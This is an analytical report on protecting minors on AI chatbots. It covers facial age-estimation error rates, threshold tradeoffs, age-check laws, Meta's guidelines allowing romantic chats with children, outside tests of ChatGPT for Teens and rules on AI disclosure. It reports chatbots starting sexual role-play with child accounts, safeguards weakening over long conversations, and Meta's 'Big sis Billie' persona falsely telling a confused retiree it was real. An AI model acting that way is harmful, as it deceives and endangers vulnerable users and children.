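Few independent error rates exist for predicting age from behaviour, because an outside tester would need the account histories of many people whose ages are known. Estimating age from faces is much easier to test. NIST has run dozens of algorithms on millions of government photographs and found that ages around 18 are difficult to estimate.

One of NIST's tests follows Challenge 25, a rule that shops use when selling alcohol. Anyone who looks 25 or older passes, and everyone else has to prove their age in another way. The gap between 18 and 25 leaves room for error. The table shows the share of people at each age whom three algorithms judged to be at least 25, in the August 2025 update of the evaluation by Hanaoka and colleagues. Idemia had the lowest rates at these ages and Hangzhuo AIlu the highest. Yoti is a large supplier of age checks.

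| True age | Idemia | Yoti | Hangzhuo AIlu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.8% | 3.9% | 44.4% |
| 17 | 1.9% | 6.7% | 52.2% |
| 18 | 3.0% | 8.7% | 59.0% |
| 19 | 5.7% | 15.9% | 66.3% |
| 20 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 71.7% |

For a service with a minimum age of 18, the first two rows show children who pass by mistake, and the other three show adults who correctly pass. Idemia's algorithm passes only 2% of seventeen-year-olds, but it also sends 97% of eighteen-year-olds and 90% of twenty-year-olds to another check. Even with a very good face-based system, a service has to ask many young adults for a document unless it lets more children through. Hangzhuo AIlu's algorithm passes more than half of seventeen-year-olds, so a parent learns very little from being told that a service uses facial age estimation.

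These photographs came from immigration offices, where the lighting was decent and people faced the camera. NIST also tested webcam pictures taken at borders, and the algorithms let through more minors when the picture was poor. The quality of a selfie taken in a dark bedroom may well be worse than either.

Error rates also vary by sex and place of birth. One of the better algorithms, from Innovatrics, classified 17% of seventeen-year-old girls born in East Africa as 25 or older, compared with about 2% of boys born there and none of the boys born in Eastern Europe. The 17% could be off by about four points because the samples are small, but the gap is far larger than that. Hanaoka (2025), in *FATE*, reports average errors ranging from 1.8 years for men born in Eastern Europe to 3.3 years for women born in East Africa.

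Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the newest algorithms have narrowed these gaps. The lowest false positive rate for Challenge 25 in NIST's May 2026 results was 1.7%. NIST had planned to add new sets of photographs after the 2025 tests, so this figure may not be directly comparable with those in the table.

The Australian trial tested systems on people in schools and shops, and passed anyone whose estimated age was at or above the age limit. Without a margin for error, the results were much worse. At a limit of 16, the systems passed 38% of thirteen-year-olds, 59% of fourteen-year-olds and 73% of fifteen-year-olds. They wrongly rejected 13.9% of sixteen-year-olds, 8.7% of seventeen-year-olds, 2.4% of eighteen-year-olds, 6.3% of nineteen-year-olds and 4.0% of twenty-year-olds.

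Even these results look better than they should, because the Age Check Certification Scheme left out two providers that did consistently badly at this limit. Its text also gives rejection rates of 8.5% for sixteen-year-olds and 2.6% for seventeen-year-olds, which are lower than the rates in its table and look like the table's figures for people a year older. The trial's advice is more useful than its headline that age estimation "can be done". Under that advice, a service with a limit of 18 might accept people who appear to be at least 21, reject those who appear to be under 15, and ask everyone in between for other evidence.

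The trial reported average errors of 2.55 years for people with the lightest skin, 2.60 for the middle group and 3.01 for the darkest. It called these differences acceptable under the four-fifths rule, a US standard for detecting discrimination in employment, because no group's error was too far from the average. But average error is the wrong measure for an age limit because, as Hanaoka and colleagues point out, it doesn't show how many people the system judges to be much older than they are. The Guardian's analysis of the same data, described in Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial’s statement on bias called into question in data analysis*, found lower accuracy for people of Indigenous and south-east Asian background. The trial also reported that some of its subgroup samples were too small.

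### Moving the threshold

A model that predicts age gives each account a score, and the company chooses the score at which it starts treating the user as a minor. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100,000 belong to minors, and its system correctly flags 90% of the minors but wrongly flags 5% of the adults.

- It misses 10% of 100,000 minors, which is 10,000.
- It restricts 5% of 900,000 adults, which is 45,000.

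A third of the 135,000 accounts in teen mode belong to adults. Moving any classifier's threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. The stricter and looser settings below are also invented.

| Setting | Minors caught | Adults flagged | Minors missed | Adults restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 80% | 2% | 20,000 | 18,000 |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 10,000 | 45,000 |
| Stricter | 95% | 12% | 5,000 | 108,000 |

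Moving from the looser setting to the middle one protects 10,000 more minors and restricts 27,000 more adults, or 2.7 adults for each minor. The next step protects only 5,000 more minors and restricts another 63,000 adults, or 12.6 for each minor. The ratio rises because the remaining teenagers are the ones who most resemble adults.

ChatGPT's proportions of minors and adults may be similar. The Youth AI Safety Institute cites OpenAI's claim of more than a billion weekly users in September 2026, and the earlier estimate of 100 million minors would be about a tenth of that. With that many users, the middle setting would miss 10 million minors and restrict 45 million adults.

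NIST has measured the same tradeoff on real faces. With a legal limit of 18, changing how old someone must look to pass had these effects for Yoti's newest algorithm in the August 2025 results.

| Must look at least | Minors who pass | Adults who need another check |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 4.8% | 5.3% |
| 25 | 1.6% | 9.2% |
| 28 | 0.4% | 15.2% |
| 31 | 0.1% | 21.6% |

NIST gave older teenagers more weight than younger ones in the column for minors. It weighted every adult age from 18 to 71 equally, so a chatbot with many users in their twenties would send a larger share of its adults to another check than the table suggests.

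Appeals make a stricter setting easier to defend. If 80% of the 45,000 restricted adults in the illustrative example proved their age, only 9,000 would stay restricted. The opposite error has no similar correction, because a teenager whom the service treats as an adult has little reason to complain. A company with a quick and private appeal process should therefore accept wrongly flagging many adults as minors. Those errors are much harder to justify if the company disables accounts or makes people wait weeks for an answer.

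### Should the law require age checks?

Some laws already require age checks. The argument for extending the requirement to chatbots generally is that voluntary measures protect children only on the services that adopt them. Koh argues that safeguards can't reach every young user while accounts are optional and nobody checks the age people enter, and that users will move to whichever chatbot has the fewest restrictions. The second point is probably the best argument for a mandate, because a company that checks ages strictly may lose users to a competitor that doesn't, and a common rule would remove that disadvantage. Lim Sun Sun, a communication professor whom Koh quotes, adds that mandatory checks would make companies take more responsibility for their younger users.

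Ambrose (2026) argues against checking every user's age in the report *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, published in August 2026 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank. Ambrose says that legislators are copying rules that already work badly for social media, and that age checks inconvenience adults and reduce privacy by forcing chatbot companies to collect more personal information. The report also opposes banning minors from chatbots, because they would lose the benefits along with the risks.

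The worry about personal information is well founded. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said a breach at a contractor might have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' government IDs, which some of them had sent to appeal a decision about their age. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part A* warns that some providers may keep data they don't need because they expect regulators to ask for it later. The digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia rejects the claim that the technology as a whole is "private, efficient and effective", and points to significant gaps and margins of error.

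Checking identity documents carries more privacy risk when the service is a chatbot, because a leak that connected a passport to a year of conversations about someone's marriage would be far worse than a leak of either alone. OpenAI reduces this risk by keeping the conversations itself and leaving the document with Persona. But age prediction also intrudes on privacy, since OpenAI analyses how adults use ChatGPT in order to find the children. According to OpenAI, users who don't want this can verify their age by giving Persona a selfie or a document, if their account offers that option.

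Teenagers can also easily avoid mandatory checks in ways that no chatbot company controls, such as using an older sibling's account, a foreign service that ignores the law or an open-weight model on a home computer. These workarounds are a better reason to have modest expectations of a mandate than to reject one. Many children will use whichever chatbot is already on their phone, and a check that stops most of them is worth having even if it doesn't stop the most determined.

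ITIF's alternative is a "trustworthy child flag". Congress would require operating systems to let parents mark a device as a child's, and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block the user from that content. Parents would set it once per device, and adults would not have to prove anything. Its weakness is that it is optional. In the illustrative example, if the parents of 60,000 of the 100,000 minors turned it on, the flag would restrict almost no adults but miss 40,000 children, four times as many as the middle setting. The children it missed might be those whose parents supervise them least online.

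The flag would work better alongside age prediction than in place of it. If prediction caught 90% of the 40,000 children without a flag, 4,000 would remain, and the company wouldn't have to flag any more adults than before. Prediction might do worse on these children, but the combination would almost certainly work better than either method alone.

Zhang Renwen, a communication researcher also quoted by Koh, proposes making youth safety filters the default for everyone. A service could then ask for proof of age only from people who want something unsuitable for children, such as romantic role-play. Other adults would not have to show identification, and mistaken age predictions would matter much less because the service would no longer rely on them to unlock anything.

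This seems a better basis for a legal requirement than checking everyone at sign-up, since it limits checks to the features that create the risk. Adults would still have to give up some privacy for legal entertainment, and the people who most want a companion chatbot may be especially reluctant to attach their name to it. The law should therefore accept several forms of proof, including some that don't reveal who the user is, and require companies to delete the evidence once they have established the user's age.

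## Preventing romantic and sexual role-play with minors

A service that knows a user is fifteen has to decide what its chatbot may say to them and then make the chatbot follow those rules. Chatbots often break such rules, but in the best-known failure the rules themselves permitted romance with children.

### Meta's chatbot guidelines

On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that set out what the company's assistant, Meta AI, and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram could say. The rules permitted a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to Global News, which carried the story in *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. Jackson (2025), in *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*, gives the document's title as "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Reuters found that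 Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

The document allowed a chatbot to flirt with a child but not to describe sexual acts to them in role-play. A filter for explicit words would have enforced that rule fairly well, but it would have let all the romantic content through.

Written permission for such replies does more damage than a lapse in enforcement, because companies use documents like this to judge which replies are acceptable, and those judgements feed into training and testing. A chatbot that flirted with a thirteen-year-old would therefore have passed, and reviewers checking it against the rules would have had no reason to fix it.

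Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages on romance with children after Reuters asked about them, according to Computing's *Meta’s AI guidelines allowed chatbots to engage in sexualised chats with minors*. A spokesman called the passages erroneous and admitted that the company had enforced its policies inconsistently. The next day, the US senator Josh Hawley (2025) complained in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* that Meta had retracted the passages "only after this alarming content came to light". Another senator, Edward Markey, had already written to the company about its chatbots in September 2023.

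Stanford Law School's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025) summarises the view of Evelyn Douek, who studies how tech companies regulate speech. She distinguishes a platform that lets a user post something troubling from one that produces the material itself. Social media companies have long been able to say that their users wrote the offending words, but Meta could not say that about what its own chatbots wrote.

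Later in August 2025, Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers, which it had previously permitted, and would limit which AI characters teenagers could use. In October it announced controls that would let parents switch off one-to-one chats with the characters. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to all the characters until a new version was ready, but keep the Meta AI assistant available to them.

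### Why romance is hard to detect

A classifier that scores messages one at a time can miss intimacy that builds between a chatbot and a minor over several weeks. A fourteen-year-old might start talking to a chatbot that plays a character from a fantasy series. In the first week they discuss the plot. In the second, the character asks how school went, and she gives it a nickname. By the fourth, it says good night to her every evening and sounds hurt when she has been away. The classifier would pass all of these messages because two friends could have exchanged any one of them.

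A classifier that reads the whole conversation can do better, but it has to process far more text, and someone has to decide where friendship turns into romance. Many innocent conversations will also contain more romantic language than the fourteen-year-old's. These may include a boy asking for advice about a girl in his class, or a pupil rewriting the balcony scene from *Romeo and Juliet*.

The way language models work makes the problem worse, because a model writes each reply as a continuation of all the text it has been given, including the company's instructions, the persona and the earlier messages. After two hundred affectionate messages, another affectionate message is the most natural continuation. The instruction to avoid romance is still there, but it is now a few lines in a very long text that is mostly affectionate. A memory feature extends this across conversations by saving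 facts about the user and adding them to later chats, so even a new chat can begin partway into a relationship. A devoted persona also makes the model more likely to continue, since turning cold would be out of character.

Sometimes the chatbot starts the romantic or sexual role-play. Common Sense Media, a US group that reviews media and technology for families, describes a Character.AI companion that "initiated abusive and sexual interactions" with a 14-year-old user who later died by suicide. Checking what the user writes does little in cases where the chatbot initiates.

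There is fairly good evidence that safeguards weaken as conversations get longer. OpenAI conceded in August 2025 that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), testers of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI found that the chatbots gave appropriate, apparently scripted replies to clear mental health prompts in brief exchanges but did much worse in long ones. They used teen accounts and protections where the companies offered them. The tests were about mental health, so they don't show how quickly a rule against romantic role-play weakens. But the mechanism is the same, and romantic role-play depends on long conversations more than most harms do.

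A safeguard that is equally reliable in every reply is still more likely to fail at least once in a long conversation, because there are more replies. If a chatbot follows the rule in 99.5% of its replies, and the replies are independent, the chance of at least one lapse is about 10% over 20 replies and 63% over 200. Real replies are not independent, because the model builds on the earlier text, so one lapse makes another more likely. A company that tests its chatbot with single messages could truthfully report 99.5% even if the chatbot lapses in most long conversations.

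### Early tests with children's accounts

Outside testers, who are adults, usually test this safeguard by registering an account with a child's age and writing as a child would. Unlike a test for CSAM, this does not require anyone to produce illegal images, though it can be unpleasant work.

In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported on several months of tests in which it held hundreds of conversations with Meta's chatbots. The chatbots engaged in sexual role-play even with accounts registered to minors, and some did so in the licensed voices of celebrities. Meta called the testing manufactured and said that sexual content made up 0.02% of the replies its chatbots had sent to under-18s over 30 days. It nevertheless blocked minors' accounts from sexual role-play with Meta AI.

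The newspaper's findings and Meta's figure can both be right. A share of 0.02% is one reply in 5,000, so if teenagers received a hypothetical 100 million replies that month, 20,000 of them would have been sexual. Those replies would not have been spread evenly. A teenager who kept returning to a flirtatious character might see hundreds, while one who only wanted help with homework would see none. Averaging over all replies hides the children most at risk, and the share of teenage users who received any such reply would have been much more informative. Meta's figure was also for sexual content, so it may have left out romantic talk that Meta's guidelines still permitted at the time.

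In September 2025 two US campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, reported that their researchers had recorded 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours of conversation with 50 Character.AI characters, using accounts registered to children aged 13 to 15. The largest category was grooming and sexual exploitation, with 296 interactions, about one every ten minutes. The rate depends on what the researchers counted as harmful and which characters they chose, so it doesn't show what an average child encountered on the service. But a working safeguard could not plausibly have allowed 296 such exchanges in 50 hours, however the researchers steered the conversations.

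These results are for products that have since changed. The Youth AI Safety Institute lists ratings from the same period of "Unacceptable Risk" for Meta AI and "High Risk", one level lower, for both ChatGPT and Gemini's teen version.

### Changing the chatbot, removing it or involving parents

Companies have responded with three designs, which depend on different things going right.

| Design | What has to work | What teenagers lose |
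|---|---|---|
| Change how the chatbot behaves with minors | The service knows the user's age, and the model keeps to the rules in every reply | Very little |
| Remove open-ended chat for minors | The service knows the user's age | All free conversation, including the harmless kind |
| Give parents controls and alerts | The parent links an account, the alert arrives and the parent responds well | Some privacy |

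OpenAI has mainly changed how its chatbot responds to minors. In September 2025 it announced that ChatGPT would direct users it identified as under 18 to a version with its own content rules, because a reply to a 15-year-old "should look different" from a reply to an adult, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it is rolling out new safety measures for ChatGPT users*. That December, OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17, a draft of which the company had shown to the American Psychological Association. The principles list romantic or sexualised role-play among the higher-risk areas where the model should take extra care.

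ChatGPT for Teens followed on 18 August 2026 with stricter rules. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the updated principles bar ChatGPT from using romantic language, encouraging emotional dependence, engaging in first-person sexual role-play or claiming to have feelings. Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) adds that it also can't use terms of endearment.

These rules are much better suited to romance that develops gradually than Meta's were. The ban on first-person sexual role-play applies even when nothing is explicit, so the model only has to detect that it is speaking as the user's partner, not assess how sexual the scene has become. The ban on claiming feelings should stop many relationships much earlier, when the character says it missed the user. The role-play rule covers only the first person, so the model can still help a teenager write a love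 story about two other people.

The rules describe how OpenAI wants the model to behave, though, and they work only if training and instructions make the model follow them. OpenAI also lets teenagers adjust the chatbot's style with settings such as "friendly" and extra warmth or enthusiasm. Torney and Radesky suggest in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that such a voice may affect a teenager emotionally, whatever the model has been told to claim about itself. This is plausible, because a chatbot can sound very fond of someone without using any forbidden phrase.

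In October 2025, facing lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, Character.AI announced that it would remove open-ended chat with its characters for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it limited their chats to two hours a day, which it said it would reduce further. Teenagers could still use the characters to make things such as videos and stories. Without open-ended chat, a romance cannot build up over hundreds of messages, and the company does not need a classifier that can tell close friendship from romance. An outsider can also check the rule in minutes by registering as a 15-year-old and looking for the chat box. This protection depends on age assurance, because a child who passes as an adult gets the full adult product.

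Parental controls give families part of the work of protecting teenagers. A parent who links their account to a teenager's on ChatGPT can set Quiet Hours, when the app shuts down, and receive alerts in what OpenAI calls "limited high-risk situations". OpenAI lists these as suicide, self-harm, violence and, since September 2026, eating disorders. The list does not include romance, so the alerts are not designed to tell parents if a teenager comes to regard ChatGPT as a boyfriend or girlfriend.

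There are decent reasons for leaving romantic conversations out of parental alerts. An alert could reveal to a hostile parent that their child is gay, and teenagers who expected such alerts might stop asking honest questions about relationships. But leaving them out means the alerts can't serve as a backup if the model fails to refuse romantic role-play. The alerts also cover only linked accounts, and a teenager can unlink at any time. Torney and Radesky say that experience with social media shows parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand them or never turn them on.

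### How ChatGPT for Teens performed

The Youth AI Safety Institute published the most detailed public test of any of these designs on 7 October 2026. The institute, which is part of Common Sense Media and gets some of its funding from companies it evaluates, rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. It asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until the company could offer them a safe version.

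According to its assessment, the institute tested ChatGPT with teen accounts between 13 July and 17 August, before the launch, and ran the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts from 25 August to 28 September, after the launch. The two rounds came to more than 4,000 prompts, split about equally. Repeating the tests was a good idea because it helps show whether the new mode changed anything. But OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the institute can't separate the effect of the teen settings from that of a different model. The institute also did not measure how consistently its testers scored the same reply, and it left out voice, image generation, group chats and the style settings that worried Torney and Radesky.

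#### Romance and friendship

ChatGPT refused every direct request for romantic or sexual role-play, stated the boundary and changed the subject. It had done the same before the new mode launched, so the mode does not explain the refusals, but they are a strong result for a product that so many teenagers use.

ChatGPT did worse when testers took the relationship for granted. Some wrote as if it were already their partner, such as by asking a jealous question or offering to buy it a present, and ChatGPT answered as the partner. None of these messages contained the kind of declaration that its safeguards caught. The institute still concluded that ChatGPT did not directly facilitate romantic role-play, which seems generous, since the under-18 rules forbid this kind of playing along. Although ChatGPT reliably refused to begin a romance, it did not reliably detect one that the user treated as already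 under way. In a real conversation that built up over weeks, detecting an ongoing romance would matter more than refusing to begin one.

Violent role-play showed a related weakness. ChatGPT would say that it would not play out a scene, or that it would keep the scene non-graphic, and then narrate it in the first person anyway. A test that checks only the opening sentence of a response would miss this failure.

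The institute tested friend-like talk with 168 prompts about a teenager's everyday life and relationships, using accounts registered to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old. Most replies after the launch were functionally identical to the earlier ones, and several were almost word for word the same. ChatGPT named a favourite colour and described its interests. When told that friends thought the user talked to it too much, it took the concern seriously but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." When a tester confessed to a crush on it, it said it could not return the feeling or be a romantic partner, then offered to keep chatting "in a friendly way", with a blue heart.

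That last reply is kind, which matters because a cold refusal could humiliate a thirteen-year-old, but it doesn't suggest talking to someone else. When testers described a risk from another person, such as a stranger online or an aggressive brother, ChatGPT reliably named a trusted adult they could turn to. It rarely did so when the possible problem was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT.

Break reminders might interrupt such an attachment, but testers saw only two in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in chats of more than 150 messages. None appeared in three-hour sessions in which testers sent almost 400 prompts across several chats. The reminders seem to depend on the length of a single chat, so a teenager who starts a new chat for each subject may never see one.

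#### Crises and parental alerts

Much of the institute's criticism is unrelated to romance. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of its 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. The results came from accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent.

| What the reply did | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
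| Referred the user to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any of these or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The drop from 77% to 74% amounts to about six prompts and could well be chance. The drop in replies that named a hotline is harder to attribute to chance, particularly for depression, where the share fell from 63% to 3%. For suicide and self-harm, it fell from 88% to 77%. However, ChatGPT generally did not supply harmful methods, and the institute's clinicians judged much of what it told teenagers to be sound.

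To check the parental alerts, testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent and discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating explicitly for up to an hour. None of these conversations triggered an alert. Across the wider testing, which lasted weeks, the testers received four alerts. Two came before the launch, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after. The two that came after the launch arrived within an hour.

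The institute infers that alerts depend on a long history of worrying conversations rather than on how serious any one message is. But OpenAI told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and it has since added this to its help pages. According to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), OpenAI argued that the findings could be inaccurate because most of the testing might have finished before the parental controls were active.

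The accounts that produced alerts had a long history and, presumably, had been linked for a long time, so they fit either explanation. New accounts that still produced no alerts after being linked for more than three hours are better evidence. The institute says there were some, but not how many. In any case, OpenAI's reply confirms that alerts may not work for hours after a parent links an account, and the company did not tell parents this when it launched the product.

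#### Accounts registered to adults

The institute also registered accounts as 19-year-olds and had testers write as young adolescents. Over seven days, during and after school hours, they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats about subjects such as middle-school homework, summer camp and lifts from parents. Some said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, but the accounts stayed on the adult version.

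*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that its age prediction deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks. The seven-day test was therefore too short to show that the accounts would never have switched. OpenAI added that users get some extra content protection during the wait, though it is weaker than in ChatGPT for Teens.

A single statement about age is unreliable because an adult may be joking, quoting someone or writing fiction, and a system that acted on every such statement would move many adults into teen mode. But hardly any adult repeatedly claims to be 13 while asking for help with middle-school homework. OpenAI could apply the teen rules to that conversation immediately and wait for more evidence before deciding the account's long-term status. An adult would lose very little from a few hours without romance, whereas a child could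 otherwise spend two weeks on a version without the full teen rules.

#### What the rating measures

The remaining complaints concern schoolwork and data. Teenagers could easily leave the tutoring mode that parents had scheduled. With that mode off, ChatGPT completed all 80 homework assignments in that part of the test, up from about 80% before the launch. OpenAI told Fried that it deliberately made the schedule flexible after talking to education experts and teenagers. The institute also objects that OpenAI uses teenagers' conversations to train its models unless they or their parents opt out.

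OpenAI disputes that the assessment reflects how its safeguards work in practice, and told Fried that its own, larger data show an increase in hotline information displayed to under-18s over the same period. That increase could be real without contradicting the institute, because more teenagers might have raised these subjects, or ChatGPT might have given out hotlines where nobody needed them. The institute did find some unneeded referrals, as ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 ordinary questions about ADHD. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the share of serious disclosures that received a referral.

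The institute scored ChatGPT on eight principles and gave it the worst rating on two, "High" on four and "Moderate" on two. It based the overall rating on the severity and likelihood of each harm rather than averaging the scores. Missed crisis referrals automatically pushed the main safety score to "Unacceptable". A parent worried only about sexual role-play would therefore find ChatGPT considerably safer than its overall rating suggests, but one worried about a lonely child becoming attached to it would have good reason for concern. The results apply to ChatGPT as it was in September 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganised version of the whole rulebook on 29 October.

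### Would it be better to keep teenagers out?

The institute wants OpenAI to turn off teenagers' access for now. Ambrose opposes bans because children would lose the benefits, and says the response to sexual content and one-sided attachments should start with parents, who know what their own child can handle. Good controls would let each family set its own limits.

The institute's own results support the worry about lost benefits. ChatGPT's advice on friendships, family conflict, coming out and puberty was generally appropriate for the user's age, and a teenager with nobody safe to ask would lose that advice. The argument about parents is weaker. Torney and Radesky object that most families don't use the controls, and relying on parents, like ITIF's child flag, could miss the children whose parents supervise them least.

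A ban could also send teenagers to worse services. Suppose the average teenager on a service faces some amount of harm h, a share q of them move to another service after a ban, and the other service is k times as harmful. The average harm was h before the ban and is

q × k × h

afterwards. The ban reduces harm only if q × k is less than 1. If the alternative is three times as harmful, for example, the ban helps as long as fewer than a third of the teenagers move there. This leaves out the lost benefits, which count against any ban.

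Nobody has published good estimates of q or k, but their likely values vary widely between products. For romantic role-play, ChatGPT is already among the safer options because it refuses direct requests. Many alternatives would be several times worse, so even a small number of teenagers switching to them could cancel the gain. There is some evidence that companion services are worse in other ways too. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* describes a study in which Ryan Brewster and colleagues posed as teenagers in a crisis and found that companion chatbots responded appropriately much less often than general assistants.

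Character.AI in 2025 was the opposite case. If the campaign groups' results were close to typical, its characters were already about as harmful as the alternatives, so k was close to 1 and a ban would help unless nearly everyone moved to a similar service. Its teenage users also lost less of value, since few people relied on its fantasy characters for help with schoolwork such as chemistry.

This is a reason to restrict companion features for minors, such as romantic personas and characters that claim to miss the user, while leaving general assistants open to them under strict rules. As with age checks, the restriction would work much better if it applied to every service that offers such features. Companies should also introduce it gradually. Markey cites a Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of US teenagers had used a companion chatbot at least once, and some will have grown attached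 to a character. Character.AI gave its users about four weeks' notice. A fourteen-year-old who loses what feels like her closest friend needs some warning, and the service should use that time to help her find a person to talk to.

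## Making an assistant say that it is an AI

A chatbot that poses as human can harm an adult as easily as a child, so the safeguard against it applies to users of every age. This safeguard has four parts. The service tells users at the outset that they are talking to an AI, and it reminds them during long conversations. The chatbot answers truthfully when someone sincerely asks what it is, and it does not claim to have things that only a human could have, such as a body, a home or a medical degree. Many products do some of these and fail at others.

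### How companies build each one

An opening notice is usually a label in the interface, such as "AI" beneath the chatbot's name, or a recorded sentence at the start of a phone call. The company that runs the app adds it, so it appears regardless of what the model writes. It costs the company little, but users can easily miss it. In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) note that Character.AI and Claude used small type for their labels in January 2026. They suggest that this may be deliberate, because a faint label can satisfy transparency rules without disturbing people who want to feel immersed. A notice also protects only that app's users, since another developer could connect the same model to a phone line without adding one.

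The app handles reminders by running a timer and inserting a fixed message when the time is up. This uses ordinary code, so it is much more reliable than prompting the model to give them. The difficulty is deciding what time to count. If the timer restarts after every break, someone who talks to a companion for 20 minutes at a time, 15 times a day, will spend five hours with it and never see a three-hour reminder.

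Whether an assistant answers truthfully when asked if it is an AI depends on the model itself. Developers can reward honest answers during training and train the model to keep giving them even when instructed not to. They can also add a filter that recognises questions about identity and replaces evasive replies. Gausen and colleagues discuss all of these methods and reject a simpler one, a standard "safe phrase" that would make any AI identify itself. Users would have to know the phrase, it would probably be in English, and anyone who wanted a deceptive model would know exactly which response to train away.

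Companies can prevent false human details by barring things like a street address or a nursing career from a persona's biography, and by scanning replies for invitations to meet. But ordinary conversation is full of small human touches, and most mislead nobody. In its Model Spec of 27 October, OpenAI (2025) lets the assistant answer pleasantries naturally, so when a user asks how it is, it can say it is "chugging along as always". The spec does not let it tell a lonely user that it wishes it could be there to hold them. A cooking chatbot can call a soup its favourite without doing harm, but a health chatbot that mentions its years on the ward gives people a false reason to trust its advice.

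### "Big sis Billie"

In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey, packed a suitcase to visit a woman he had met on Facebook Messenger, who was in fact a chatbot persona called "Big sis Billie". He had suffered a stroke in 2017 and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. Horwitz (2025) reports in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, a Reuters investigation, that Wongbandue fell near a car park while hurrying through the dark to catch a train, and injured his head and neck. He died after three days on life support.

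Meta created this chatbot itself, although users create most of the chatbots on its platforms. It was a variant of an older-sister character that the company had launched in 2023 with the celebrity Kendall Jenner. The conversation was about a thousand words long. A notice at the top stated that AI generated the messages, but Billie's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed beneath her name in small type. Her profile also had a blue tick, which Meta uses to mark profiles as authentic.

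Wongbandue asked several times whether Billie was real. The chatbot replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" It later gave him a New York address and a door code.

Meta had therefore provided an opening notice, which its chatbot then contradicted. A three-hour reminder might never have appeared in such a short conversation. But he did ask, and a truthful answer at that moment, when he had doubts, was the product's best chance to correct him. His daughter Julie thinks it would probably have deterred him from believing that someone was waiting in New York. Nobody can be sure, since he was confused and had already dismissed his family's warnings.

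The internal Meta document that permitted romantic talk with children placed no restrictions on chatbots claiming to be real people or proposing to meet users, according to Horwitz. Billie and other Meta personas were still doing both four months after the death, in conversations with a Reuters reporter. Meta declined to explain why it allowed chatbots to tell users they were real. Alison Lee, a former Meta researcher, told Reuters that putting chatbots among people's private messages makes them seem even more human, because users have learned to treat that part of the app as personal.

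### What company rules allow

Anthropic has the clearest rule. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith distinguish sincere assertions from performative ones, which both sides know do not express the speaker's own view. If a user asks Claude to play a human, Claude can speak as that human without lying. A business that builds a product on Claude may give Claude a new name and personality and have it avoid confirming which company's model the product runs on, but may not instruct it to claim to be human when a user asks "directly and sincerely". The wording thezvi quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* bars Claude from denying to such a user that it is an AI, even while it is playing another AI persona.

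In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI made honesty a default that explicit instructions from a developer or user could override. In its example, a developer sets up a chatbot called Fred and doesn't want users to know that it runs on GPT-4. When a user asks, Fred is allowed to reply that it isn't sure and is "just a bot named Fred", which hides the model but still tells the user that Fred is a bot. More generally, the model was to follow developers' instructions "without trying to police the truth", and OpenAI warned developers that using the model's output to mislead people might violate the company's usage policies.

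Anthropic therefore wants the model to refuse to pose as human, which protects the user during the conversation. OpenAI's 2025 rules left more to enforcement against developers, which may come only after somebody has lost money. OpenAI's approach has some merit, because a developer can have information that the model lacks. A developer may know, for example, that trainee police negotiators agreed to a realistic pretence before they logged in. But the model can't verify such an agreement, and a fraudster could claim one just as easily. A developer with a real agreement loses little if the model admits to being an AI on the rare occasions when a trainee seriously asks.

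Companion services have tended to use labels in the interface to disclose that their characters are AI. A Character.AI spokesperson told Reuters that the company prominently informs users that its characters aren't real people. This covers every character, including those users invent, which the company can't check one by one. But if a character insists that it is human, the user has to choose between believing the label and believing the character, which is far more persuasive.

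### When a user steps out of the story

Suppose a woman asks an assistant to play Tom, a lighthouse keeper in the 1890s, while she plays a traveller sheltering from a storm. After 40 messages, the traveller asks Tom whether he is a living man or a ghost. Tom can answer that he is alive, because the question is part of the story.

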